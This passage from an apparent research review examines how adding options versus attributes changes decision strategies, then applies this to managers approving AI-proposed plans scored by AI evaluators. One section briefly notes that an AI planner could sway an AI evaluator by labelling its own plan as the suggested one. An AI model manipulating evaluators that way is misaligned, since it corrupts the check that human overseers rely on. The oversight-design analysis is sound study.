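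Before choosing, the men rated how attractive they found each level of the eight attributes and ranked the attributes by importance. Kerstholt gave the top attribute a weight of 8, the next 7, and so on, and used the weights and ratings to calculate a total for every apartment. Kerstholt could then compare each man's choice with the apartment that ranked highest for him under weighted addition.

| Apartments × attributes | Share of scores looked at | Variability of search | Difficulty, out of 9 | Agreement with weighted addition |
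|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 6 × 4 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 2.9 | 0.89 |
| 3 × 8 | 0.63 | 1.67 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| 6 × 8 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 4.7 | 0.83 |

Variability is the standard deviation, across apartments, of the number of scores a man looked at. Agreement runs from 0, if he chose the apartment with the lowest total, to 1, if he chose the one with the highest.

The two middle tables both hold 24 scores, and the men looked at 63% of them in each. Adding apartments and adding attributes therefore had the same effect on depth of search. But variability was almost twice as high with three apartments and eight attributes as with six apartments and four attributes. Across all four tables, only the number of attributes had a significant effect on variability. If uneven reading indicates a noncompensatory rule, adding attributes made the men switch to one, but adding apartments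 did not.

The men's own ratings followed the same pattern. They rated the tables with eight attributes as harder, but the number of apartments made no significant difference. An increase from three to six apartments may have been too small for them to notice.

### The same behavior on a longer scale

The variability measure is the standard deviation of the number of scores read for each alternative, so it can rise when attributes are added even if the strategy stays the same. Suppose a tenant drops one of three apartments after reading its rent and reads everything about the other two. With four attributes, the tenant reads 1, 4 and 4 scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.4. With eight attributes, the same strategy means reading 1, 8 and 8 scores, and the standard deviation rises to 3.3.

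One way to correct for this is to divide the variability by the number of attributes. Another is to divide it by the average number of scores the men read per apartment, which was about 3.0, 2.5, 5.0 and 3.8 in the four tables. The figures below are calculated from Kerstholt's averages and have not been tested for significance.

| Apartments × attributes | Variability as reported | Divided by number of attributes | Divided by scores read per apartment |
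|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 6 × 4 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 3 × 8 | 1.67 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 6 × 8 | 1.73 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

After the first correction, the effect of extra attributes almost disappears. After the second, extra attributes and extra apartments both make reading less even, with apartments having a slightly larger effect. The same 84 choices can therefore support three different conclusions, depending on the divisor.

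The right divisor depends on how people would have read if their rule had stayed the same. If the men had no pattern of elimination and missed scores at random, reading each of n attributes with probability p, the standard deviation of the number read would be √(n·p·(1 − p)), which grows more slowly than n. At the reading rates Kerstholt found, missing scores at random would produce a variability of at most about 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4 in the four tables.

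The men stayed below those values with four attributes and exceeded them with eight. Random gaps therefore can't account for all the uneven reading in the tables with eight attributes, and some men probably dropped apartments partway through. The longer scale explains much of the reported effect, but the extra attributes may also have had some effect.

The measure has a different weakness when the number of apartments grows. If a tenant drops five of six apartments after reading one score each and reads all four scores for the last, the number of scores read per apartment has a standard deviation of 1.1. The tenant who dropped only one of three eliminated far less but had a higher standard deviation, 1.4. In this example, variability is highest when the tenant drops half the apartments. Kerstholt found no effect of extra apartments, but this is therefore only weak evidence that the men eliminated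 no more of them.

### Which other experiments have this problem

Kerstholt describes the standard deviation of the number of scores read as the usual measure of variability. Any experiment that uses it to compare tables with different numbers of attributes has the same problem. Stone and Schkade avoided this problem because all their computer systems had four attributes. It also doesn't affect what people said in the experiments by Payne and Timmermans, or the choices and response times that Pachur used to identify strategies.

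The problem therefore mostly arises when search records are used to study the effect of adding attributes. Search records tend to exaggerate that effect, so this bias can't explain why Payne and Olshavsky found no change of rule.

Peron's measure has the opposite bias. For each student, she calculated the variance in the share of time spent on each hotel. The average variance was 0.017 both with four hotels and four attributes and with eight of each, so by this measure the students had not become more selective.

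But the shares must add up to one, so the average share fell from 25% with four hotels to 12.5% with eight. A variance of 0.017 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which is about half the first average and slightly more than the second. Relative to the average share, the students' attention became about twice as uneven.

Peron's average variance across attributes also stayed the same, at 0.016. This figure is less reliable, because she reports a maximum of 0.281 for the large table, and eight shares that add up to one can't have a variance above 0.125. The data probably contain an error.

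### Reading unevenly while still making trade-offs

Even a perfect measure of uneven reading wouldn't identify the rule a person used to choose. A tenant can stop reading about an apartment because it can no longer be the best choice, as Kerstholt suggests some of the men may have done.

Suppose the tenant has already worked out A's total of 70 in the original table of four apartments. C's rent, distance and size give it 36 + 9 + 14 = 59 points. A perfect score for quiet would add only 10, so C can't reach 70 and the tenant stops reading its scores. The tenant also rules out B and D after three scores each. The tenant has read four scores for A and three for each of the others, and has still chosen the apartment that full weighted addition would choose.

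A tenant comparing apartments may stop reading about one that has fallen behind, without using a cutoff on any single attribute. When more attributes are listed, the tenant has more to skip, and so can read less evenly across apartments while still using a compensatory rule.

People may also use information they haven't read. A tenant who knows that apartments near the center tend to be small can guess the size from the location. Kerstholt cites a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, who could describe the judgments of livestock experts using only a few attributes. Experts often know how attributes go together, so they can infer several from one. Someone who relies on such guesses may read very little about an apartment and still make trade-offs.

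A person's search can also look compensatory when their choice was not, because people may read more than they use. Kerstholt suggests that some people keep looking things up after they have tentatively decided, to justify the choice. In a small table of three apartments, for example, a man could reject two on rent and then read everything about all three.

The order in which people read information is also inconclusive evidence of their strategy. Peron cites Senter and Wedell's argument that a person who changes reading order may only be applying the same rule differently. For example, a tenant can use weighted addition one attribute at a time, keeping a running total for each apartment.

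Peron also noticed that several students first looked for the hotel that was best on their most important attribute and then checked that hotel's other attributes. They began as if using the lexicographic rule, but they could still turn the hotel down if the rest was unacceptable. Across the whole search, they read by hotel about as often as by attribute, so their average score did not show the two stages.

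### Why a switch might not show in the choices

Kerstholt expected agreement with weighted addition to fall in the larger tables if the men had switched to noncompensatory rules, but it didn't fall significantly. Average agreement was 0.82 with four attributes and 0.75 with eight, and it was higher with six apartments than with three. The results were similar when Kerstholt left out the weights, and the men were about equally confident with all four tables.

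However, the experiment was too small to rule out a switch. The smallest difference in average agreement that would have been significant, calculated from Kerstholt's statistical tests, was about 0.24 for apartments and at least 0.15 for attributes.

In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, elimination by aspects achieved between 54% and 67% of the possible improvement over chance. A random choice scores about 0.5 on Kerstholt's scale, so elimination would score roughly 0.77 to 0.84. If all the men had used weighted addition perfectly in the small tables and elimination in the large ones, agreement would have fallen by only about 0.16 to 0.23.

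Kerstholt's test for apartments would have missed a fall of that size, and the test for attributes might have missed it too. The comparison is approximate because the simulation used different tables, but the agreement Kerstholt found, between 0.67 and 0.89, is close to what the men would have shown if they had always used elimination.

A fall in agreement would also have been hard to interpret, because Kerstholt calculated the totals from all the scores in the table, including any the men ignored. If a man had used weighted addition on only half the attributes, his choices would have agreed less with those totals, even though he had kept the compensatory rule.

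In an experiment cited by Kerstholt, Paquette and Kida (1988) told professionals which strategy to use when picking the firms with the highest bond ratings. More complex tasks did not reduce the accuracy of noncompensatory strategies relative to compensatory ones, and the noncompensatory strategies took less time. When two strategies lead to equally good choices, researchers can't tell from the quality of a choice which one a person used.

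A statistical model that estimates weights from the choices themselves is even less sensitive, because it can approximate a cutoff with a very large weight, as Johnson and Meyer's apartment results suggest. Glöckner and Bröder (2011), in *Processing of recognition information and additional cues*, point out that a noncompensatory rule could also predict many choices even if nobody used it. They therefore identified each person's strategy from choices, response times and confidence ratings together.

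### Ratings and choices can lead to different conclusions

Researchers who fit weighted sums to people's decisions have often concluded that people make trade-offs, while researchers who record how people search for information have more often reported that people eliminate options. One reason may be that the first group usually asks people to rate every option, so they can't ignore any, while the second asks them to pick one.

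*The effects of response mode and importance on decision-making strategies* (Billings and Scherer, 1988) predicted that people would search more, and more evenly, when rating options than when choosing among them. *Accountability of the Decision Maker* (Marcy, 1990) studied decisions about which employees to dismiss and found that rating led people to search in ways that researchers associate with compensatory rules.

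An experiment that uses ratings may therefore underestimate how often people eliminate options when they have to choose. It could also miss part of the effect of adding alternatives, because people who must rate every option can't eliminate some of them early, which is one of the main ways to shorten a long list.

### Accuracy with more yogurts

In *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001) studied choices among yogurts by 909 members of a Dutch consumer panel. Everyone first made eight choices between two yogurts with seven attributes, such as price, fat content and whether the container was recyclable. They were then randomly assigned to one of six groups and made eight more choices. They could always choose to buy nothing, so the largest sets, with six yogurts, had seven alternatives.

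Conlon and colleagues estimated people's preferences with a compensatory model. They measured accuracy as the value of the chosen product and as the chance of choosing the best one, each compared with a random choice. For a consumer with average preferences, the size of the task had no significant effect on either measure.

Conlon and colleagues repeated the analysis for 500 simulated consumers with different preferences. Task size again made little difference to the value of the chosen product. The average estimate implies that the chance of choosing the best product falls by about seven percentage points when the number of yogurts rises from two to six, if nothing else changes. The researchers describe this effect as minor.

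The study provides little information about alternatives and attributes separately because it combines them into one measure of task size, the minimum number of mental steps needed to find the best product. The reported step counts for m yogurts with n attributes follow the formula 3mn − 1. Doubling the yogurts therefore increases the measure by the same amount as doubling the attributes, as it does in the step count for weighted addition.

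The combined measure may also hide opposite effects. The model estimated a consistency parameter for each choice. This parameter is higher when choices contain less random variation. The last column gives simple averages of these estimates for five of the groups.

| Yogurts × attributes | Steps | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 17 | 1.53 |
| 2 × 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| 3 × 7 | 62 | 1.58 |
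| 4 × 7 | 83 | 1.58 |
| 6 × 7 | 125 | 1.45 |

People choosing between two yogurts were less consistent when there were seven attributes than when there were three. With seven attributes, people were more consistent when there were more than two yogurts. If adding attributes makes choices less consistent and adding yogurts makes them more consistent, the two effects can cancel out in a measure that combines them.

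This is only a hint, because the sets also differed in other ways. When there was a third yogurt, for example, it was a slightly worse copy of one of the others. The study also never combined three attributes with more than two yogurts, so it can't show whether the effect of adding yogurts depends on the number of attributes.

High accuracy in this study does not mean that people made trade-offs, because someone who consistently rejected artificial flavoring would also score as accurate under the compensatory model. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people stayed accurate on larger tasks by putting in more effort, but the study did not measure effort directly.

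### Reducing complexity to a single number

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, measured complexity by how hard it is to predict the choice. If a person chooses alternative i with probability π(i), the complexity of the choice is its entropy:

H = −[π(1)·ln π(1) + π(2)·ln π(2) + … + π(m)·ln π(m)].

A choice among four equally attractive apartments has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and a choice among eight has an entropy of 2.08. But if one of the eight has a 93% chance of being chosen and the others have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.39. By this measure, a long list with a clear winner is simpler than a short list of close competitors. Extra attributes affect the entropy only by making the alternatives more or less evenly matched.

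Swait and Adamowicz applied the measure to ten sets of data on real and hypothetical choices, including commuting in São Paulo and moose hunting in Canada. In eight of them, complexity significantly affected the amount of random variation in the choices. In four of the eight, variation was greatest at intermediate levels of complexity, and in the other four it fell steadily as complexity rose.

These results are better evidence about similar options than about long lists. Each of the six studies of hypothetical choices kept the number of alternatives fixed, so complexity varied mainly with how evenly matched the alternatives were. Swait and Adamowicz also warn that their model remains compensatory. It can show that complexity makes choices more or less predictable, but not that people have started to eliminate alternatives.

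Swait and Adamowicz (1997) did try to detect changes of strategy in an earlier study of orange juice, *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*. They had 280 people make up to 16 choices each. Their model allowed people to move between three "decision states", each with its own weights. As people made more choices and the juices became hard to tell apart, the model assigned more choices to a state in which brand and sweetness mattered most.

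Swait and Adamowicz treat a move between states as a change of strategy, but their model adds up weighted scores in every state, and only the weights differ. Selective attention could produce the same result, with people still trading brand against sweetness. Every juice was described by the same set of attributes, so the study can't show the effect of adding attributes.

### The 1989 review

In 1989, Kevin Ford and colleagues published the most thorough early review of the search evidence. According to Kerstholt, they concluded that people commonly combine information in ways that a weighted sum doesn't describe. Kerstholt also cites them, among others, for the finding that people search less deeply and less evenly when there are more alternatives "and/or" attributes.

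That wording leaves open whether added alternatives or added attributes are responsible. Ford and colleagues may be right that larger tables lead to uneven search, but that would not show that extra attributes change the rule. Their conclusion also rests partly on experiments that measured variability in the way Kerstholt describes, so the scale problem may affect what they conclude about attributes.

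Marcy cites the review for the finding that people often use several rules within one complex choice. Marcy adds that researchers generally can't identify a single strategy with certainty, because a person may carry out a rule imperfectly, mix several rules, or use one that nobody has yet described.

### What gets lost when both numbers double

The students in Peron's first study opened an average of 35 boxes, counting repeats, when the table had four hotels and four attributes, and 67 when it had eight of each. They took 47 seconds with the small table and 70 with the large one. The number of boxes opened per hotel hardly changed, falling from 8.8 to 8.4.

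These figures fit both selective attention and screening. People divided their time twice as unevenly across hotels, which suggests some screening, but the figures don't show whether the extra hotels or the extra attributes led to this change.

The two middle tables in Kerstholt's results show that adding alternatives and adding attributes reduced search depth equally, but nearly all the increase in reported variability came with the extra attributes. A researcher who tested only the smallest and largest tables would miss this difference and might conclude that a larger choice makes people search less deeply and less evenly.

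A better experiment would use all four tables and include many choices in which weighted addition, weighted addition on fewer attributes, and elimination lead to different apartments. Pachur did this with diamonds, but never with more than two at a time. Each person would need to choose repeatedly from every table, because a single choice, like those Kerstholt's men made, is weak evidence of the rule behind it. The researcher could then compare the rule that best fits each person's choices with what that person read.

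## Adding AI-proposed plans or adding evaluation dimensions

When AI proposes plans and a person approves one, the system's designer can add alternatives by asking for more plans, or add attributes by having each plan scored on more dimensions. Software can easily do both, so the limit is likely to be the person's attention.

### Proposing, evaluating and choosing

Eric Drexler described an arrangement he calls an "open agency" when he was a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. People give a goal to several generative models, which produce different plans. Other AI systems, which he calls critics, help select among the plans. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Drexler contrasts this arrangement with a single AI agent that has its own goals, plans in private and then acts.

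Drexler argues that this separation makes AI safer because the plans have to be written down where others can inspect them. Even very capable models can fill any of the roles. He expects users to discard most of the plans the models generate, so it matters who discards them and by what rule. In a footnote, he suggests that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This rule is noncompensatory but reasonable, because it is hard to weigh the merits of a plan one can't understand.

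*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a research system in which participants read a brief and some private notes, answer an AI planning agent's questions, and accept or reject its plans. Each plan appears on a card that can also show the result of checking the plan under the task's true conditions. A session allows at most three plans, and the data cover 79 sessions on 22 tasks. In another experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some users could add, delete or split steps in an AI assistant's plan before the assistant carried it out.

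With only three plans, most people in the older experiments would have weighed them against one another, but a designer could just as easily ask for thirty.

### Two predicted failures

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new computer system. AI systems propose plans, other AI systems score them from 0 to 10 on dimensions such as cost and risk, and a manager approves one. Higher scores are always better, so a high cost score means a cheap plan and a high risk score means a safe one. At first the manager sees only plans A to D.

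| Plan | Cost (weight 3) | Speed (weight 2) | Completeness (weight 2) | Risk (weight 3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 70 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 59 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 61 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 57 |
| E | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 61 |
| F | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 64 |
| G | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 63 |
| H | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 60 |

With four plans, the manager weighs all the dimensions and picks A. With all eight, the manager first drops every plan with a cost score below 7, which leaves B, C, E and G. The manager then compares those four on every dimension and approves G. A was the best plan and the safest, but the manager rejected it on cost before reading its risk score.

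Now suppose the manager sees only the original four plans, but the evaluators add scores for staff time, training, energy use and supplier support, each with a weight of 1.

| Plan | Total on first four | Total on new four | Total on all eight | Total without risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 24 | 94 | 67 |
| B | 59 | 24 | 83 | 74 |
| C | 61 | 21 | 82 | 64 |
| D | 57 | 24 | 81 | 66 |

A is still the best plan. But a manager who makes trade-offs among seven of the eight dimensions and leaves out risk will approve B, the riskiest of the four plans.

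This second failure needs explaining, because people tend to skip what they think matters least, and risk has one of the two largest weights. The manager might still skip the risk score because it comes last, because it is technical, or because the evaluators seem to have dealt with risk already. In Spinks and Mortimer's experiment, people left some important warnings on medicine labels unread.

The manager who approves G has missed a better plan but knows that G's risk score is 5, while the manager who approves B doesn't know that its risk score is 3. Not knowing the risk score is usually the worse mistake when a plan could do serious damage. A manager can also make both mistakes at once, because people tend to use fewer attributes when they have more alternatives to consider.

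The example with eight plans is also unlucky. If scores on different dimensions are unrelated, the plans that pass a cost cutoff will tend to be cheaper than average and no worse on anything else. A manager who cuts eight plans to four and compares those carefully should do better, on average, than one who was offered only four. The cutoff is more dangerous if cheaper plans tend to be riskier, for example because they save money by leaving out backups.

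Continuing to make trade-offs is not always safer, either. A plan with tens for cost, speed and completeness and a zero for risk would total 70, the same as A. If some risks are unacceptable however well a plan scores elsewhere, a cutoff on risk is the right rule. A minimum risk score of 6 would leave A, C, F and H, and the manager could then weigh those four and choose A.

### Choosing among AI-generated designs

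Recent experiments have tested parts of these predictions. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students, including 29 drone hobbyists, to choose the best drone for a job from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated designs. The students saw each set as pictures, as performance figures with charts, and as both together. A choice counted as correct if it was the design that a formula ranked highest on hover time, lift and cost.

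The students were correct less often with 8 or 16 designs than with two. This is weak evidence that longer lists impair judgment, because random picks would be right half the time with two designs but only one time in 16 with 16 designs. Each set also belonged to a different problem, and the two-design problem was easy because the better drone cost less, could hover about twice as long and could lift nearly twice as much.

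One student commented that three asymmetrical designs were "immediately ruled out", and another looked for the best figures "among the designs that look reasonable". This is the two-stage process that researchers had seen with apartments, and the students screened the designs by something they could see at a glance. The comments show that people do this with AI-generated options, but they can't show that people do it more when there are more options.

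Pictures also changed choices when there were only two drones. Of the students who had picked the better drone from the figures alone, 55, more than a third, switched to the more conventional-looking one when they also saw a picture. Two options can't have overwhelmed them, so an easily seen feature can outweigh strong figures even when the list is short.

Some of the 55 may have been right to switch. Xu and colleagues told the students the designs might not work in real life and asked them to use their engineering judgment. The formula did not include anything a picture might show, such as whether a drone would be hard to repair, so any student who acted on such a concern would have counted as less accurate.

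### When more AI outputs help

Seeing several AI outputs can also improve people's judgment. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent what it would cost to take a class to an aquarium. The agent assumes all the children live in the state and returns a price that is correct only for residents. The teacher can check the price against the aquarium's website and still miss the assumption. A second plan with the price for non-residents would reveal it.

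An added alternative can draw attention to an attribute. The older experiments mostly gave people a table that already listed all the attributes. A person who approves a plan may not know which attributes to consider, and comparing plans is one way to find out.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. They showed each person AI-generated analyses of two questions, such as whether a larger group of capuchin monkeys is more likely to win a fight. For one question, the person saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses that used different reasonable methods and reached different results. Participants gave their own estimates before and after seeing the analyses.

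The main measure was how far a person moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has a weight of 0.6. The next table gives the estimated effect of seeing several analyses instead of one, and of seeing nine instead of three. Mental load is on a scale from 1 to 9.

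| Measure | Several instead of one | Nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +26 seconds |
| Load from the difficulty of the task | +0.67 | +0.35 |
| Load from the way the display presented it | +0.41 | +0.11 |
| Productive mental effort | +0.18 | −0.17 |

People who saw several analyses relied less on an extreme result, though they took longer and found the task harder. Few thought of alternatives on their own. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would do next, only six named a specific alternative variable or model.

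The researchers conclude that returns diminish between three and nine analyses. The estimates point that way, but only 24 people saw each number of analyses, and every estimate in the last column is consistent with no effect. The benefit of seeing several analyses may also be smaller in practice, because an agent that shows only one result won't always show the most extreme one.

The task also differed from approving a plan because participants could combine nine results by taking something near the middle, as several did, while a manager can't approve the average of nine plans. Some participants were closer to the manager's position because they looked for the single correct analysis, as was one who chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. That last choice shows how extra plans could make it easier for a manager to approve what they already wanted.

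People may also leave extra outputs unread. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) compared people who saw one response from a language model with people who saw many. Those who saw many did not report a significantly higher workload. The paper suggests this may be because they hadn't engaged with the extra responses enough to feel the difference. If people seem comfortable with ten plans, a designer should therefore check whether they have read them all.

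### Rating plans on eight dimensions

The best evidence about evaluation dimensions comes from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what an AI agent should do after it has caused harm, for example by installing malicious software. The researchers asked people to compare recovery plans and explain their choices, and drew eight dimensions from the explanations. In a second study, 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of AI-written plans. For each pair, they rated both plans on all eight dimensions and then said which one they would want the agent to carry out.

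The table shows how a one-point increase in one rating changed the odds that people would choose a plan when the other ratings stayed the same. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients that Li and colleagues report.

| Dimension | Change in odds | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +29% | Yes |
| Focus on the core problem | +28% | Yes |
| Avoiding side harms | +9% | No |
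| Communication | +9% | No |
| Respect for users' choices | +6% | No |
| Likelihood of success | −2% | No |
| Preventing a recurrence | −8% | No |
| Comprehensiveness | −27% | Yes |

People preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans. One participant chose to freeze a website immediately, even though the other plan was more thorough. We would expect such trade-offs with two alternatives, even when there are eight attributes.

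The result for side harms is the most relevant to the risk column. Everyone had to rate side harms, so nobody could have skipped them entirely, yet they had no clear effect on which plan people chose. If people gave side harms no weight even after rating them, making a manager read the risk score may not be enough for it to affect the manager's choice.

But the experiment doesn't show that people ignored side harms. The range of uncertainty is from a 9% decrease in the odds to a 32% increase, so side harms could have mattered as much as speed did. The ratings may also be unclear because the question was about whether a plan caused side harms, but the definition beside it was about how well the plan avoided them. Some people may therefore have given high ratings to harmful plans.

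People also disagreed about which plan was better. For 130 pairs with two raters, agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value. The importance of some dimensions also depended on the situation, with respect for users' choices counting for more in cases about mental health support. An average over 230 people can therefore misrepresent someone who cares a great deal about side harms.

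Every participant rated all eight dimensions, so the experiment can't show what adding dimensions does. Testing that would require a group that rated only four dimensions and another that could choose which dimensions to read.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of AI-proposed plans and the number of evaluation dimensions separately. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) comes closest. It gave AI models a game earlier used with people, in which the player chooses among baskets of prizes and pays to reveal how many of each kind they hold. Games had two or five kinds of prize and five or six baskets, in all four combinations. But the games with six baskets were also the ones that included a suggestion to the player, so the effect of the extra basket can't be separated from the effect of the suggestion.

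A direct test could use the four tables from the earlier factorial designs, with four or eight plans and four or eight dimensions. Each table would include one plan with a serious fault visible only in the risk column, and one excellent but somewhat expensive plan. Researchers would record what people read and which plan they approved. If each person made one decision, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in approvals of the faulty plan would take about 200 people per table, or 800 in all.

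Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence on how the numbers of alternatives and criteria matter in aided choice comes from a study without AI-written plans. In *The contribution of a decision support system to complex educational decisions* (2005), 840 teachers chose solutions to educational dilemmas by intuition and recorded how important each criterion was to them. A computer then used those weights to calculate which solutions they should have preferred. The number of alternatives explained more of the difference between the teachers' choices and the computer's than the number of criteria did.

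This fits the claim that added alternatives disrupt trade-offs more than added attributes do. But part of the result could be due to chance, because two methods that pick at random agree half the time when there are two alternatives and a quarter of the time when there are four. Adding criteria doesn't change how often they agree by chance. The comparison also can't show which rule the teachers used.

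Timmermans and Vlek (1994), in *An Evaluation Study of the Effectiveness of Multi-attribute Decision Support*, also evaluated decision aids at different levels of problem complexity. Comparing several levels is important because an aid could help most with large problems, where people struggle by themselves, or help least there, because people have to give it more weights and scores.

Consumer research offers another reason to treat the two additions differently. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) summarizes work by Fasolo and colleagues in which extra attributes could improve decisions by giving people more information about the options, while adding options could make decisions worse when the new ones brought difficult trade-offs. A risk score is a useful extra attribute if people read it.

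Choosing among public projects resembles choosing among plans more than choosing among apartments does. Tomas Peeters had ten people think aloud as they put together a set of projects using descriptions and scores. They used weighted addition, unweighted addition and elimination by aspects, and some mixed these rules. So people do use elimination when the options are proposals for action, but a study of ten people can't show how often they do, or whether a longer list would make them do it more.

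The next table separates what researchers have observed with AI outputs from what we can only infer from other choices.

| Question | Observed with AI outputs | Inferred from other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Do people reject options on one feature? | Yes, some students did with drone designs | Yes, with apartments, job candidates and dating profiles |
| Do they do so more when there are more options? | No direct test | Yes, in most experiments |
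| Do they leave more dimensions unread when there are more of them? | No direct test | Yes, with medicines and other products |
| Do they use a dimension once they have read it? | Unclear for side harms | Not always |
| Can extra options improve judgment? | Yes, when several analyses replaced a single extreme one | Yes, if the new options are better and people find them |

### Letting a machine make the shortlist

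If eight plans are too many, an AI evaluator could pass only the best three to the manager. Xu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of designs on display at one time, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises against offering too many options. With the right weights, an evaluator would select A, F and G, and the manager could compare all three in full.

Li and colleagues found some direct evidence that machine ranking can help. They trained a model on people's preferences between recovery plans and used it to rank an agent's candidate plans. When people watched videos of the results, they preferred the agent with the ranking model to the one without it about two-thirds of the time.

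The main objection is that the screening still happens, but now the machine does it. If the evaluator applies a cost cutoff, A disappears just as it did when the manager applied one, and the manager never knows that A existed. An evaluator that learned its weights from managers who overlooked risk would rank the plans by cost, speed and completeness, and pass B, E and G to the manager, with risk scores of 3, 4 and 5. The manager would then have no safe plan to choose, even after reading every score carefully.

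A model that learns from people's choices could acquire this fault, since side harms had little measurable effect on the choices that Li and colleagues collected. Using a different evaluator may change the ranking without making it more reliable. When Li and colleagues replaced the human judges with a language model, it preferred an agent that ranked plans by the eight written dimensions, while people slightly preferred the agent trained on people's choices. Both differences were within the margin of error.

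AI evaluators also have weaknesses. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* found that AI models respond strongly to the way a choice is presented, so a planner might influence the evaluator by labeling its own plan as the suggested one. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when AI agents make them. A shortlist of three similar plans would lose much of the benefit that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in seeing real alternatives.

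How people use a recommendation affects how much harm a bad one can do. Rosen and Olshavsky (1987), in *A Protocol Analysis of Brand Choice Strategies Involving Recommendations*, gave shoppers in a computer simulation both product facts and recommendations. Some used the recommendations to decide which brands to consider. Others used a recommended brand as the standard for judging other brands.

Suppose the evaluator recommends G. A manager who considers only recommended plans will approve it. A manager who uses G as the standard might compare it with A and find that A costs more but scores higher on speed, completeness and risk. The second manager can correct the evaluator's mistake if A is still on the screen. A designer could therefore show some plans the evaluator rejected next to the recommended ones, with the reason for each rejection.

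Showing the manager even one rejected plan, chosen at random, would provide a check on the evaluator. If the evaluator forwards three of eight plans and wrongly rejects the best, the manager has a one-in-five chance of seeing it. Over ten such decisions, the manager has an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the wrongly rejected plans, but would still have to notice that it was better.

The same design guidelines suggest listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, preselecting it so that people don't have to read the others. That saves time when someone is choosing a word to complete a text message, but when a plan needs human approval, it encourages people to approve without reading.

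### Requiring people to read the risk score

The system could keep the approval button locked until the manager has opened the risk score. To prevent the first failure, the manager has to see each plan's risk score before rejecting it, because a rule that covers only the plans still under consideration would come too late for A, which the manager has already rejected. With eight plans, the manager would have at most eight more scores to read.

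The objection is that people can open a score without using it. Participants in the study by Li and colleagues had to rate side harms for both plans, not just read about them, and the ratings still had no clear effect on their choices. People may also learn to click through a required step, especially if the risk scores are usually good.

Asking for a written reason might hold their attention better. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomized comparison in which 129 students decided which of eight AI writing suggestions to adopt, with or without having to justify their decisions. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. Planting flaws in plans would also help test whether people have understood the risk score or only opened it. But writing a reason takes time, and some people will write whatever supports a choice they have already made.

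A designer can avoid relying on attention by setting a minimum risk score in advance, so that no plan below it can be chosen for being cheap. But this is still a cutoff, and it depends on an AI system having scored the risk correctly, which the manager may be unable to check.

### Grouping the dimensions

Eight dimensions are easier to take in when grouped under three or four headings. In *A Comparison Of Evaluation Techniques For Decision Analysis Involving Large Attribute Sets*, Thompson, Iacovou and Shirland had 165 people evaluate a list of 20 job attributes. They compared spreading points over the whole list with a technique that broke the task into groups of three. The second technique gave more reliable results, and people found it easier to use.

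This supports breaking up a long list when people have to say what matters to them. It doesn't show that people choose better plans from a grouped display, because the participants evaluated job attributes rather than choosing among jobs.

Giving each group a single score can hide a bad result. Suppose the designer combines risk with staff time, training, energy use and supplier support as "operations", and shows the average. B scores 3 on risk but averages 5.4, while A averages 6.6, so a six-point gap on risk shrinks to a 1.2-point gap between the averages. Showing the worst score in each group would keep B's low risk score visible, but it would also make a poor energy score as prominent as a serious danger. The simplest solution is to group the minor dimensions and leave risk in its own column.

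Designers of the AI evaluators face a similar question. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) distinguishes between holistic prompts, which apply all the criteria at once, and analytic prompts, which ask for a separate judgment on each. It includes the number of criteria among the factors that make a rater's task demanding. If a designer asks for an overall score, the manager may therefore never see a separate risk score. Asking for separate scores keeps the risk score available but adds columns.

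### Showing the table in stages

A staged display shows part of the table first and the rest later. Xu and colleagues suggest starting with performance figures and adding pictures later, so that people judge a design before its appearance can put them off. For the company's plans, the designer could show risk and completeness first, and reveal cost only after the manager has marked which plans are worth considering.

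Whoever decides the order then has a large influence on the choice. Suppose two managers each want a score of at least 7 on the first dimension they see. With eight plans, the one who sees cost first drops A, while the one who sees risk first keeps A, F and H. The designer in effect chooses the first aspect in an elimination by aspects. But people may not stick to their first judgment. The 55 students who switched away from the better drone had been willing to choose it from the figures alone, and still changed their minds because of the picture.

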